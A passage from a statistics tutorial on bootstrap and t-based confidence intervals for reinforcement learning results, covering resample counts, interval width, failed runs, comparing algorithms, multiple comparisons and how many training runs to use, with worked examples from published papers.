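Simulation noise matters more when an interval ends close to a value of interest, or when the confidence level is very high. Both conditions arose in *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning* (2026), which uses six seeds to compare ways of dividing training updates between two prediction tasks. With B = 1,000, only about three resampled values lay beyond each end of its 99.375 percent intervals, so the researchers raised B to 20,000. The main conclusions stayed the same, but one exploratory 95 percent interval that had narrowly excluded zero now ran from -0.1794 to 0.0019. More resamples can't settle such a borderline result because the experiment still has only six seeds.

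A modest B can be enough when no interval is borderline. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that use tools, reports that raising B from 500 to 2,500 made no difference for one group of 90 percent intervals.

With three runs, the interval hardly depends on B. There are 27 ordered resamples, and one of them contains the worst score three times. This resample has a probability of 3.7 percent, which is more than the 2.5 percent that the interval leaves out at the lower end, so the exact lower end is the worst score. The upper end is the best score for the same reason, so a 95 percent percentile interval from three runs is their range.

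*How Much, Then Where* (2026), which trains language-model agents, drew 10,000 resamples from three seeds and acknowledged that having so few seeds makes the bootstrap distribution discrete and the coverage approximate. It also resampled test items within each seed, which smooths the distribution but doesn't add seeds. All three of its intervals for the difference between two methods excluded zero, but the paper treats the new method's win with every seed in every environment as stronger evidence. That is sensible, because when all three paired differences have the same sign, the interval will exclude zero unless resampling the test items widens it enough to include zero.

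The bootstrap fails when all the scores are the same, because every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. Corazza and colleagues faced this problem when estimating the probability that a new run would reach a certain phase of a task in most test episodes, since in some cases all 50 runs did. They instead used a Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, which gives 92.9 to 100 percent for 50 successes in 50 runs.

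### What papers and software use

In published work, B has varied more with the type of result than with the number of runs. Henderson and colleagues used 10,000 resamples and the pivotal method in 2017. Agarwal and colleagues used the percentile method, with 50,000 resamples for summary scores and 2,000 for the bands around curves, which need an interval at every checkpoint. Corazza and colleagues made the same choices in 2026, with 50 runs per algorithm.

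*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) also used 50,000 resamples and the percentile method, but with three runs on each of 56 Atari tasks. Resampling runs separately within each task produces far too many combinations to list, so the practical option is to draw resamples at random, though all 50,000 still come from the same 168 runs.

Since resampling takes seconds and training can take days, 10,000 resamples are a reasonable minimum for a headline result. To check whether that is enough, the experimenter can repeat the resampling with another random seed and see whether the reported digits change.

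Software defaults differ in both the type of interval and the number of resamples:

- SciPy's *bootstrap*, a function in the main Python library for scientific computing, computes a 95 percent BCa interval from 9,999 resamples. It also offers the percentile and pivotal methods, the latter under the name "basic", but not the studentized one. Users can add resamples to an earlier result without starting again.
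- seaborn, a Python plotting library, uses the percentile method with 1,000 resamples to draw its default 95 percent interval.
- rliable, the library that Agarwal and colleagues released with their paper, implements their recommended method: percentile intervals from runs resampled within each task. The paper's own settings are 50,000 and 2,000 resamples, as above.

The SciPy documentation describes the percentile method as "rarely used in practice", although it is the usual choice in the reinforcement learning papers above. Different bootstrap methods can give very different intervals when the scores are lopsided. For the five runs, the lower end would be about 1,620 with SciPy's default, about 1,960 with seaborn's, and 2,260 with the pivotal method used by Henderson and colleagues. A reader who sees only "95 percent bootstrap interval" can't tell which method was used.

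Seaborn's option names can also mislead. *Statistical estimation and error bars* explains that "pi", short for "percentile interval", shows the spread of the data, while "ci" shows the percentile bootstrap interval. For the five runs, "pi" would draw a bar from 1,370 to 3,480. The "ci" option resamples the values it receives, so it needs one score per run.

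## Reading the width of an interval

The width of a confidence interval measures how precisely an experiment has estimated an average. It only partly reflects how stable the algorithm is, though readers often take it as a measure of that too. A table by Henderson and colleagues shows the difference. They trained DDPG, ACKTR, TRPO and PPO on four simulated robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo, with five runs for each pairing of algorithm and robot, and computed 95 percent pivotal intervals. The robots were HalfCheetah and Hopper, which appeared earlier; Walker2d, which walks on two legs; and Swimmer, which moves through a water-like fluid.

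Each cell below gives the mean return, the interval and the relative width, which is the width divided by the mean. For TRPO on Hopper, the relative width is (3,076 − 2,854)/2,965, or 7 percent.

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574), 58% | 3,888 (2,288 to 5,131), 73% | 1,254 (999 to 1,464), 37% | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165), 74% |
| Hopper | 1,632 (607 to 2,370), 108% | 2,546 (1,875 to 3,217), 53% | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076), 7% | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847), 10% |
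| Walker2d | 1,582 (901 to 2,174), 80% | 2,285 (1,246 to 3,235), 87% | 3,072 (2,957 to 3,183), 7% | 2,926 (2,514 to 3,361), 29% |
| Swimmer | 31 (21 to 46), 77% | 50 (42 to 55), 26% | 214 (141 to 287), 68% | 107 (101 to 118), 16% |

(The percentages come from the unrounded figures in the paper's supplement, which matters for the small returns on Swimmer.)

Henderson and colleagues concluded that TRPO and PPO were the most stable algorithms, and that very wide intervals may call for more runs. The table's averages over the four tasks support the first conclusion. The mean relative width is 30 percent for TRPO and 32 percent for PPO, compared with 60 percent for ACKTR and 81 percent for DDPG.

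Relative width also varies by task. On HalfCheetah, PPO's relative width is larger than DDPG's and about eight times what it is on Hopper. On Swimmer, TRPO's reaches 68 percent, nine times what it is on Hopper. Stability therefore depends on both the algorithm and the task, so narrow intervals on Hopper are little reason to expect narrow ones elsewhere.

A narrow interval can also mean that every run did equally badly. On Swimmer, the robot can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing without really swimming. PPO's whole interval lies below that value, so its runs were consistent but probably poor. TRPO's wide interval might come from some runs that got stuck near 130 and others that learned to swim, although this can't be confirmed from the table.

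Variation between seeds depends on the settings and the score, as well as the algorithm and the task. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) compares methods for learning to reach goals from recorded data. For CRL and QRL, results often varied more between seeds under the more successful settings, while for a third method, GCIVL, they varied less under those settings on two of the four tasks. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the larger code-writing model's success rate barely varied between seeds, but the rate at which its programs exceeded time or memory limits had standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.3 points.

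### What the width is made of

If the mean of n runs varies roughly along a bell curve, a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of it. The standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between runs, so

width ≈ 2 × 1.96 × s/√n ≈ 3.9 × s/√n

For DDPG on Hopper, Henderson and colleagues also report a standard error of 459 for the same mean. The formula therefore predicts a width of about 1,800, close to the actual width of 1,763. However, the multiplier depends on the method. For five runs, it is about 3.5 with the percentile or pivotal bootstrap and about 5.6 with Student's t, so two widths are comparable only if the same method produced them.

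In the formula, the interval's width depends on the algorithm's instability, s, and the number of training runs the experimenter chose, n. The table shows the widths for a fairly stable algorithm and for one whose s is three times as large.

| Runs | Width if s = 1,000 | Width if s = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,753 | 5,259 |
| 10 | 1,240 | 3,719 |
| 45 | 584 | 1,753 |
| 100 | 392 | 1,176 |

The erratic algorithm with 45 runs gets the same width as the steady one with five. Someone who compares intervals from two papers to see which algorithm is more reliable may therefore be comparing how many runs each paper used. Henderson and colleagues used five runs throughout, so their widths can be used to compare how unstable the algorithms are. When the numbers of runs differ, a reader can estimate each algorithm's standard deviation by multiplying the width by the square root of the number of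 runs and dividing by 3.9.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that reporting an interval as a measure of variation is a misuse, because intervals shrink with more runs. They trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 robot-control tasks and instead measured the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores. By this measure, PPO generally varied more than SAC, and its returns on one task, walker-stand, ranged from about 200 to 900. PPO looked stable in the 2017 table partly because of which algorithms and tasks the table included.

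### The width is itself an estimate

An experimenter calculates s from the same few runs as the mean, so the width is uncertain too. For bell-shaped scores, the size of this uncertainty follows from a standard result. If σ is the true standard deviation, the quantity (n − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five runs, 95 percent of that distribution lies between 0.484 and 11.14. Solving for σ gives

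- lower limit: s × √(4/11.14) = 0.60s
- upper limit: s × √(4/0.484) = 2.87s

The standard error of 459 for DDPG on Hopper corresponds to an s of 1,026, so the true standard deviation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 610 to 2,950. More runs narrow this range, but slowly:

| Runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
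| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.2 |

With five runs, the observed spread can underestimate the true spread by a much larger factor than it can overestimate it, which is one reason to trust a wide interval more than a narrow one.

Comparing two widths is harder still. If two algorithms have the same true spread and five runs each, one observed standard deviation will be at least 3.1 times the other in about one in 20 comparisons. On HalfCheetah, PPO's 74 percent is only about 1.3 times DDPG's 58 percent, so the difference is no evidence that PPO is less stable there. The eightfold and ninefold differences between tasks are much harder to explain by chance, even considering that they are among the largest in the table.

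These calculations assume normally distributed scores, but Tanaka and Mahmood's results suggest that this is often wrong. They applied a standard normality test to each set of 100 scores, and only about 32 percent of the sets passed. When failed runs are rare, a sample of five can easily include none, and the observed spread will then be much too small.

### When relative width misleads

Dividing an interval's width by the mean score lets readers compare widths across tasks with different scoring scales, such as HalfCheetah, where scores are in the thousands, and Swimmer, where they are in the tens. But the ratio only makes sense if zero is a meaningful score and the mean is well above it.

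Relative width can become very large when the mean score is near zero. In *RLDISCOVER*, the baseline's three runs on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, scored -31.6, 52.2 and 180.0, for a mean of 66.9. A percentile interval from three runs is their range, so the width is 211.6 and the relative width is 316 percent. If every run had scored 65 points lower, the width would have been the same, but the relative width would have been over 11,000 percent. Ratios between algorithms' scores have the same problem. The paper's largest reported improvement, a factor of 363, comes from a robot-arm task on which the baseline averaged only 5.0.

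Tasks can also add an arbitrary constant to the score. Hopper gives a bonus for each step the robot survives, so a robot that stays up for the full 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points from the bonus alone. If all of TRPO's agents did so, subtracting the bonus would lower the mean from 2,965 to 1,965 without changing the interval's width, and the relative width would rise from 7 to 11 percent.

Negative scores make it even more obvious that relative width depends on where zero is placed. In the simplified Mountain Car example from earlier, eight runs scored -131 and two scored -200. The mean is -144.8 and the percentile interval is 34.5 wide, which is 24 percent of the mean's absolute value. If we instead count points above the worst possible score of -200, the mean is 55.2 and the same width is 63 percent of it.

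Tanaka and Mahmood avoid the problem by dividing by the range of possible scores. This works well for the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control tasks whose returns run from 0 to 1,000 by design. The MuJoCo tasks have no such limits, so Tanaka and Mahmood used the lowest and highest returns in their own experiments. Another researcher would get different percentages from different experiments.

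Badly chosen rescaling limits can hide a large effect. *RLDISCOVER* rescales Mountain Car returns so that the worst possible result, -200, becomes 0.908. The baseline failed in all ten runs and the evolved program succeeded in eight, yet their rescaled scores were 0.908 and 0.937. For this reason, the paper reports the number of successes instead. Where no scale is natural, an experimenter can give the interval's width in points, next to a score difference that would matter in practice.

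### What can lie behind a wide interval

Very different sets of runs can produce almost the same interval. The three sets of ten scores below all have a mean of 3,000, a standard deviation of 949 and a standard error of 300.

| Pattern | Scores | 95 percent percentile interval |
|---|---|---|
| One failed run | nine at 3,300, one at 300 | 2,400 to 3,300 |
| Two clusters | five at 2,100, five at 3,900 | 2,460 to 3,540 |
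| Even spread | equal steps from 1,590 to 4,410 | about 2,440 to 3,560 |

The first interval is lopsided, which suggests a failed run. The other two are nearly identical, although in one case no run scored within 900 points of the mean. A single failure is worth investigating because it may have a fixable cause. When the scores form two clusters, no agent performs near the mean, so how often each outcome occurs is more informative. When the scores are evenly spread, the mean is a reasonable summary, and the main problem is that it is imprecise.

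All three patterns occur in practice. On a robot-arm task called pick-place, *RLDISCOVER*'s evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. The mean, 964.7, is far from all three scores, and the paper describes the result as a solution that "sometimes trains".

The DQN agents that Patterson and colleagues trained on Mountain Car also fell into two clusters. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a paper on training agents to operate a computer, reports two clusters on its hardest test case. About 40 percent of runs scored near 0.09 and 60 percent near 0.80, so the average of roughly 0.52 falls between the clusters. The evidence for separate clusters is only suggestive, because it comes from ten runs and a test for more than one peak gave p = 0.07.

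*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) gives an example of an even spread. Its agents learned to reach different goals in an 8×8 environment, and their success rates in testing ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67 with no obvious gap. Their success rates during training were much closer together, so this spread was hard to see in the training curves.

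### Plotting every run

The simplest way to tell these patterns apart is to plot one dot per run beside the interval. Corazza and colleagues did this for all 50 seeds. On a simulated gene therapy task, one version of Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method, had a dense cluster of low returns and a broad range of higher ones. In 16 of the 50 runs, the agent completed a key part of the task at most 15 percent of the time. On a traffic task, the plot showed that every TCIRL run finished above every run of one of the DQN versions, which non-overlapping intervals for the means could not establish.

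Standard deviation bands are not a substitute. In Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments, 30 percent of PPO runs failed on pendulum-swingup, a task in which the agent swings a pendulum upright. If 30 of 100 runs score 0 and the rest score 800, the mean is 560. One standard deviation either side covers about 190 to 930, which leaves out every failed run. The 95 percent confidence interval for the mean is about 490 to 630, which contains no runs.

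The average learning curve can mislead in the same way, by rising smoothly to a level that no agent reaches. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore draw every run's curve faintly and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of performance. With a few runs, all the curves fit on one plot without highlighting.

Five runs are still a small sample when plotted individually. For the DQN agents on Mountain Car, a mean of -425 with clusters near -450 and -250 implies that roughly one run in eight belonged to the better cluster. At that rate, a set of five runs would include none from the better cluster about half the time.

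When the plot does show clear successes and failures, two numbers describe the results better than one mean. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds the same pattern outside reinforcement learning, in language models trained to add long numbers. It reports the share of runs that exceed 20 percent accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs. For the evolved program on Mountain Car, the equivalent numbers are eight successes out of ten and an average of -131 among the successes. Both are necessary because the average alone would hide the failures.

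Poor performance alone is rarely a good reason to drop a failed run. Patterson and colleagues note that researchers who study rats in mazes often exclude animals that perform badly, but can justify this because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers rarely have a comparable explanation. A run that finished normally but learned nothing is evidence about the algorithm, unlike a run that crashed because a disk filled up.

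### Why some runs fail, and what helps

In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) looked for the cause of such failures. They chose five tasks on which earlier results had varied a lot and trained DrQ-v2, a relative of DDPG that learns from camera images, 40 times on each. On a walking task, most runs did well and differed little, but several had learned nothing after 500 episodes, and most of those had still learned nothing after 1,000. These few runs accounted for most of the variation.

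The researchers then tested the possible explanations one at a time:

- Unlucky starting conditions. They started pairs of runs with the same initial network and the same early experience, but let everything else vary. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated. Ten pairs per task can't rule out a small effect, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that some starting networks are doomed.
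- An unforgiving environment. They replaced some of a trained agent's actions with random ones. Performance fell gradually rather than collapsing, so success did not depend on getting every action exactly right.
- Poor image processing. They gave new agents the image-processing layers of an agent that had already learned the task. The average standard deviation barely changed, from 181 to 174.

The failed runs differed from the others in the size of their actions. The agent's network produces a number x, and the function tanh(x) squeezes it into the allowed range from -1 to 1. Learning depends on the slope of this function, 1 − tanh²(x), which is 1 at x = 0 but only about 0.0002 at x = 5. If x is very far from 0, the action sticks near -1 or 1 and the network receives almost no signal about how to change. All the runs seemed to begin in this state, and the minority that failed never escaped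 it.

The most effective single remedy was to rescale the vector of numbers entering the network's final layer to length 1, which keeps x from growing out of control. Combined with a penalty on large values of x and some extra training of the image-processing layers, it cut the standard deviation on the walking task from 350 to 6 and raised the mean from 769 to 964. Since width depends on s/√n, narrowing the original agent's interval that much just by adding runs would have taken more than 3,000 times as many. With further changes for tasks that rarely give rewards, the average standard deviation over 21 tasks fell by a factor of more than three, which narrows an interval about as much as using nine times as many runs.

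Lower variation is not always an improvement, since an algorithm that always fails has very narrow intervals. Spectral normalization, another remedy that Bjorck and colleagues tried, reduced the average standard deviation from 181 to 105 but also reduced the average return from 405 to 279.

Scores vary for different reasons in other systems. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* combined three separately collected batches of training data with eight seeds each, and found that the seed explained at most 10 percent of the variation in scores. Most of the rest came from the choice of batch and from differences the experiment could not attribute, although three batches are too few to measure the effect of batch choice well. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, O'Keeffe (2026) trained an agent to solve algebra problems step by step. When he scaled up the experiment tenfold,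 the agent either learned the task or got stuck in each run. Choosing practice problems on which the agent was making progress seemed to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

A fix that works for one algorithm may not work for another. When Tanaka and Mahmood added the rescaling from Bjorck and colleagues to PPO, alone or with a related technique called layer normalization, the gap between good and bad runs generally narrowed. For SAC, the same changes mostly left the gap unchanged or widened it.

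## Comparing two algorithms with intervals

Experimenters usually compute intervals to find out whether one algorithm performs better than another. This comparison depends on the uncertainty of the difference between the two means, which needs its own interval. Many experimenters instead draw the two algorithms' intervals side by side and treat any overlap as a sign that the difference could be due to chance. This check is too strict because each interval shows the uncertainty of only one mean.

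### Why overlap is the wrong test

Suppose two algorithms' mean scores are independent and each has a standard error of 100. Each 95 percent interval extends 196 either side of its mean, so the intervals overlap until the means are 392 apart. The standard error of the difference is √(100² + 100²), or about 141, so the 95 percent interval for the difference excludes zero once the means are about 277 apart. Means between 277 and 392 apart therefore differ significantly even though their intervals overlap.

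The p-values below give the chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the algorithms had the same true mean.

| Gap between means | Do the two intervals overlap? | 95 percent interval for the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | yes | -77 to 477 | 0.16 |
| 300 | yes | 23 to 577 | 0.03 |
| 350 | yes | 73 to 627 | 0.01 |
| 400 | no | 123 to 677 | 0.005 |

The overlap check adds the two margins of error, as if one mean were far too high and the other far too low at once. This rarely happens when the errors are independent. The correct margin for the difference between the means is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, which is always smaller than their sum. The two calculations differ most when the intervals are equally wide, and barely differ when one is much narrower than the other.

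*Contrasting Diversity Values*, an ecology paper, simulated 10,000 comparisons between populations with the same mean. The 95 percent intervals overlapped 99.5 percent of the time, so counting non-overlap as a significant difference gave a false positive rate of about 0.5 percent instead of 5. Using 84 percent intervals came closest to a 5 percent rate. But readers would probably mistake them for the usual 95 percent intervals, so it is better to plot the difference between the two algorithms.

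A lack of overlap is more informative. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on health surveys, explains that two 95 percent intervals that don't overlap imply a p-value below 0.05, but that intervals can overlap even when the p-value is that low. *Multisensory integration of stimulus-driven and goal-driven signals during urgent saccadic choices*, a neuroscience paper that uses lack of overlap as a criterion, found that intervals that just touch correspond to p-values between 0.001 and 0.01. If one algorithm's mean lies inside the other's interval, the interval for the difference will normally include zero. If the intervals overlap but neither contains the other algorithm's mean, the interval for the difference needs to be calculated.

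Both shortcuts are reliable only if the intervals are wide enough, which is doubtful with five runs. On Hopper, Henderson and colleagues reported pivotal intervals of 607 to 2,370 for DDPG and 2,589 to 2,847 for PPO. These intervals don't overlap, yet a t-test on the same runs gave p = 0.070. The gap also depends on the type of interval, since the corresponding percentile intervals, about 894 to 2,657 for DDPG and 2,583 to 2,841 for PPO, overlap.

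Researchers still use overlap to compare algorithms. In *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning*, Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba (2026) trained agents to set a base station's transmission power for several users. They used ten seeds for most comparisons and three for some side experiments. They describe methods whose 95 percent intervals don't overlap as "cleanly separated at the 5% significance level". If the intervals are accurate and similar in width, the significance level of this criterion is about 0.6 percent, so it misses many real differences.

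In one of the paper's results, the intervals for two methods overlap even though the difference between them is significant. When users' signals interfered with each other, a neural network that predicts the immediate reward of each action averaged 1.770 bits per channel use, with a standard deviation of 0.015 between seeds. WMMSE, a classical method that involves no learning, averaged 1.752, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Textbook intervals for the two means run from 1.759 to 1.781 and from 1.741 to 1.763, so they overlap slightly. The interval for the difference runs from 0.003 to 0.033, which excludes zero, and the paper's own test gave p < 0.01.

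### Computing the interval for the difference

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, describe the bootstrap procedure for comparing two algorithms:

1. Draw a resample from algorithm A's scores and, separately, one from algorithm B's scores.
2. Subtract B's resampled mean from A's.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

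If `a` and `b` are lists with one score per run, the code is:

```
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(seed=0)
B = 10000
mean_a = rng.choice(a, size=(B, len(a))).mean(axis=1)
mean_b = rng.choice(b, size=(B, len(b))).mean(axis=1)

low, high = np.percentile(mean_a - mean_b, (2.5, 97.5))
```

The two lists can have different lengths. If the interval excludes zero, the data favour one algorithm at the 95 percent level. If it includes zero, it's still unclear which is better, though the interval still shows how large the difference could plausibly be.

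The textbook alternative is Welch's t-test, which allows the two algorithms to have different standard deviations. Its interval is

difference ± t × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The multiplier t depends on the number of degrees of freedom, which Welch's method estimates as

ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / ( (s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1) )

With five runs each, ν is 8 when the algorithms vary equally, which gives a multiplier of 2.31, and approaches 4 when one algorithm accounts for nearly all the variation, which gives 2.78. On Hopper, DDPG varied far more than PPO, so Welch's version of the test would raise the p-value from 0.07 to about 0.10.

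### When to pair runs

Resampling the two algorithms separately is correct when their runs are independent. If runs with the same seed share some source of randomness, the experimenter can resample paired differences instead. Iradukunda and colleagues had a good reason to pair runs by seed, because all methods faced the same sequence of channel conditions under each seed.

The benefit of pairing depends on the correlation ρ between paired scores. If both algorithms have the same standard deviation, pairing multiplies the standard error of the difference by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the standard error about as much as doubling the number of runs, but a correlation of 0.1 reduces it by only 5 percent. Pairing also leaves n − 1 degrees of freedom instead of up to 2n − 2, where n is the number of pairs. For pairing to narrow the t interval on average, the correlation must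 therefore exceed about 0.3 with five runs per algorithm, or about 0.14 with ten.

Pairing can't narrow the interval much when only one algorithm's results vary substantially between seeds. In the main experiment by Iradukunda and colleagues, DQN's throughput had a standard deviation of 0.939 between seeds, compared with 0.039 for tabular Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table instead of a neural network. The paired bootstrap interval for the difference ran from -0.12 to 0.99, and an unpaired interval would have been about as wide.

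### ACKTR against DDPG on Walker2d

Henderson and colleagues used ACKTR and DDPG on Walker2d to illustrate how to compare algorithms. Over five runs each, ACKTR averaged 2,285 and DDPG 1,582. A t-test gave t = 1.03 and p = 0.334. The bootstrapped difference was 44 percent in ACKTR's favour, with bounds of -81 and 112 percent.

The paper states that the difference is not significant "due to the overlapping confidence intervals of the two". The conclusion is correct, but overlap is not a valid reason for it. The t-test supports it because two identical algorithms would often differ by this much. The t value implies a 95 percent interval for the difference of about -870 to 2,280 points. ACKTR could be more than twice as good as DDPG or considerably worse, so these ten runs are no evidence that the two perform equally well.

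The percentage bounds need careful interpretation because they depend on which algorithm is the baseline. With ACKTR as the baseline, DDPG is 31 percent lower in the same table, with bounds of -91 and 1 percent. If DDPG were 91 percent below ACKTR, ACKTR would be more than 1,000 percent above DDPG, far outside the first interval.

The lower bound of -81 percent seems to come from the pivotal method. When a resample has a low DDPG mean, dividing by it produces a very large percentage, so the resampled percentages have a long upper tail. The pivotal method reflects this tail to the lower side. Reflecting the bounds back gives a percentile interval of about -23 to 170 percent. Computing the percentile interval with ACKTR as the baseline, then converting it to the DDPG baseline, gives almost the same result, -23 to 168 percent.

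For TRPO and DDPG on the same task, the choice of baseline even determines whether the interval includes zero. Relative to DDPG, TRPO's difference was 94 percent, with an interval from -23 to 153 percent, which includes zero. Relative to TRPO, DDPG's difference was -49 percent, with an interval from -70 to -29 percent, which excludes it. The t-test gave p = 0.004. An interval for the difference in points avoids this problem because swapping the algorithms only reverses its sign. If readers need a percentage, the percentile method is safer.

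### DDPG against itself

Even the right procedure sometimes finds a difference that doesn't exist. Colas and colleagues ran the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah as if it were two algorithms, with five runs each, and scored each run by its mean return over the last 100 evaluation episodes. The true difference was zero, but Welch's test gave p = 0.031 and the bootstrap interval for the difference was 259 to 1,564, so both methods favoured the first algorithm.

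A perfect 95 percent procedure would make this mistake in one comparison out of 20, and measured error rates with five runs are higher. This comparison used one score per run and an appropriate test, unlike the TRPO experiment in the first section, which averaged a test over whole learning curves. A reader could not have detected the error from the result alone. A fresh set of runs would probably have exposed it, since two identical algorithms have only about one chance in 40 of showing a significant difference in the same direction again.

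### Many comparisons

False positives become more likely as an experimenter compares more algorithms. Four algorithms give six pairs to test per task. If all four performed equally well, the chance that at least one of the six tests would give p < 0.05 is about 20 percent. It would be 26 percent if the tests were independent, but tests that share an algorithm are correlated because they use the same runs of it.

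The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For six pairs, the threshold becomes 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. If each test is accurate, this keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 percent, whether or not the tests are independent. For intervals, the equivalent correction raises the confidence level from 95 to 99.17 percent. With five runs per algorithm and equal spreads, the t multiplier rises from 2.31 to about 3.5, which makes the intervals about 50 percent wider.

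Henderson and colleagues reported t-tests for all six pairs of algorithms on each of their four tasks, without correcting for multiple comparisons. The table shows how many of these tests would be significant at each threshold.

| Task | Pairs | p < 0.05 | p < 0.0083 (six comparisons) | p < 0.0021 (24 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hopper | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
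| Swimmer | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

Of the 12 significant results, six remain when the correction covers each task separately, and three remain when it covers the whole experiment. Most of the 12 probably still reflect real differences, because 24 tests of identical algorithms would produce only about one false positive on average. The correction lowers the chance of claiming even one false difference, but it also makes real differences easier to miss.

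With few runs, correcting for multiple comparisons can make significance impossible. Iradukunda and colleagues compared eight methods, which gives 28 pairs, and reported no correction. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and compares the rank totals favouring each method. Of the 28 p-values, 21 were below 0.05, and 19 of those were 0.002. This is the smallest value the test can give with ten seeds (2/2¹⁰, or 0.00195), and it means that one method won on every seed. The Bonferroni threshold for 28 comparisons is 0.00179, so no result could have passed, however large the difference. With an eleventh seed, a method that won on every seed would have passed.

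The number of comparisons should match the number of claims an experimenter planned to make. Someone testing a new algorithm against three baselines has three comparisons per task, even though the four algorithms form six pairs. If the experimenter instead picks the most impressive pair after seeing all the results, the number of comparisons is six.

### Verdicts or intervals

Researchers disagree about whether a comparison should end in a verdict. Colas and colleagues recommend significance tests. A test with a threshold fixed in advance limits how often claims that one algorithm is better than another are wrong, as long as its assumptions hold. Real scores often violate those assumptions, so Colas and colleagues advise a threshold below 0.05.

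They also prefer Welch's test to the bootstrap interval, because the bootstrap doesn't account for having few runs and produced too many false positives in their measurements. The choice can change the conclusion, as it did in another experiment, where they compared two ways of making DDPG explore, with five runs each, and got means of 3,523 and 4,905. The bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero, but Welch's test gave p = 0.10, and the matching interval runs from about -360 to 3,130, which includes zero.

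They reject one of the tests Henderson and colleagues used, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of scores come from the same distribution. With enough runs, the test would find a significant difference between two algorithms with the same mean but different spreads, so a significant result doesn't show which algorithm is better.

Agarwal and colleagues oppose tests that sort results into significant and not significant, partly because people misread a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. They recommend reporting the size of the improvement with an interval instead. In their experiments on Atari 100k, the newer algorithm SPR had an advantage over DER that was not significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs showed it was real.

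Iradukunda and colleagues make this mistake with DQN and tabular Q-learning. Their test gave p = 0.38, and they describe DQN as having high variance "without bias", meaning that its average was no worse. But their interval includes differences of up to 0.99 bits in favor of tabular Q-learning, or 36 percent of DQN's mean.

The other reason is that even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant with enough data. The neural network's advantage over WMMSE was about 1 percent of throughput, but it was significant after only ten seeds because the scores varied so little. The interval of 0.003 to 0.033 shows how small the advantage is, which "p < 0.01" does not.

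*A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* warns that researchers misuse intervals as thresholds by checking whether they overlap each other or include zero. Agarwal and colleagues cite "huge overlaps" between intervals on the DeepMind Control Suite as evidence that many reported improvements are spurious, but overlap alone can't establish that. The better method, given in their appendix, is to compute an interval for the difference between the two algorithms whenever their intervals overlap.

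Their probability of improvement compares two algorithms more directly, by estimating how often a run of one would beat a run of the other on a randomly chosen task. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, they put this probability at only 40 to 50 percent for UCB-DrAC against PLR, an algorithm it was supposed to improve on. This measure ignores the size of the improvement, so it can't replace an interval for the difference.

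A 95 percent Welch interval excludes zero exactly when Welch's test gives p < 0.05, so reporting the interval gives the test's result as well as the size of the effect. Colas and colleagues have the stronger case on which calculation to use with few runs, and Agarwal and colleagues on what to report. For five or ten runs on a single task, an experimenter can follow both recommendations by reporting the difference in points with its Welch interval and stating how many comparisons the experiment included.

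## Deciding whether to run more and how many

A wide interval is a reason to train more agents only if a narrower one could change a decision. In the experiments by Henderson and colleagues, TRPO's interval on Swimmer is 146 points wide, or 68 percent of its mean. But its lower end (141) is above DDPG's upper end (46), so the choice between them is already fairly clear. On Hopper, DDPG's interval (607 to 2,370) overlaps ACKTR's (1,875 to 3,217) and a t-test gives p = 0.196, so more runs could show which algorithm is better.

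### The smallest difference that matters

An experimenter can best judge whether an interval is too wide by comparing its width with δ, the smallest difference in average score that would matter in practice. For example, δ might be the gain that would justify switching to a slower algorithm. The experimenter should choose δ before seeing the scores, because afterwards it is easy to pick a value that suits the results.

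Suppose δ is 400 points on Hopper. If the interval for the difference between two algorithms is narrower than 400 points, it can't contain both 0 and 400. Either it excludes 0, which is evidence that one algorithm is better, or it includes 0 and any difference is probably too small to matter. An interval 1,000 points wide may contain both values, in which case the result is inconclusive.

### From a target width to a number of runs

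An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so

runs needed = current runs × (current width / target width)²

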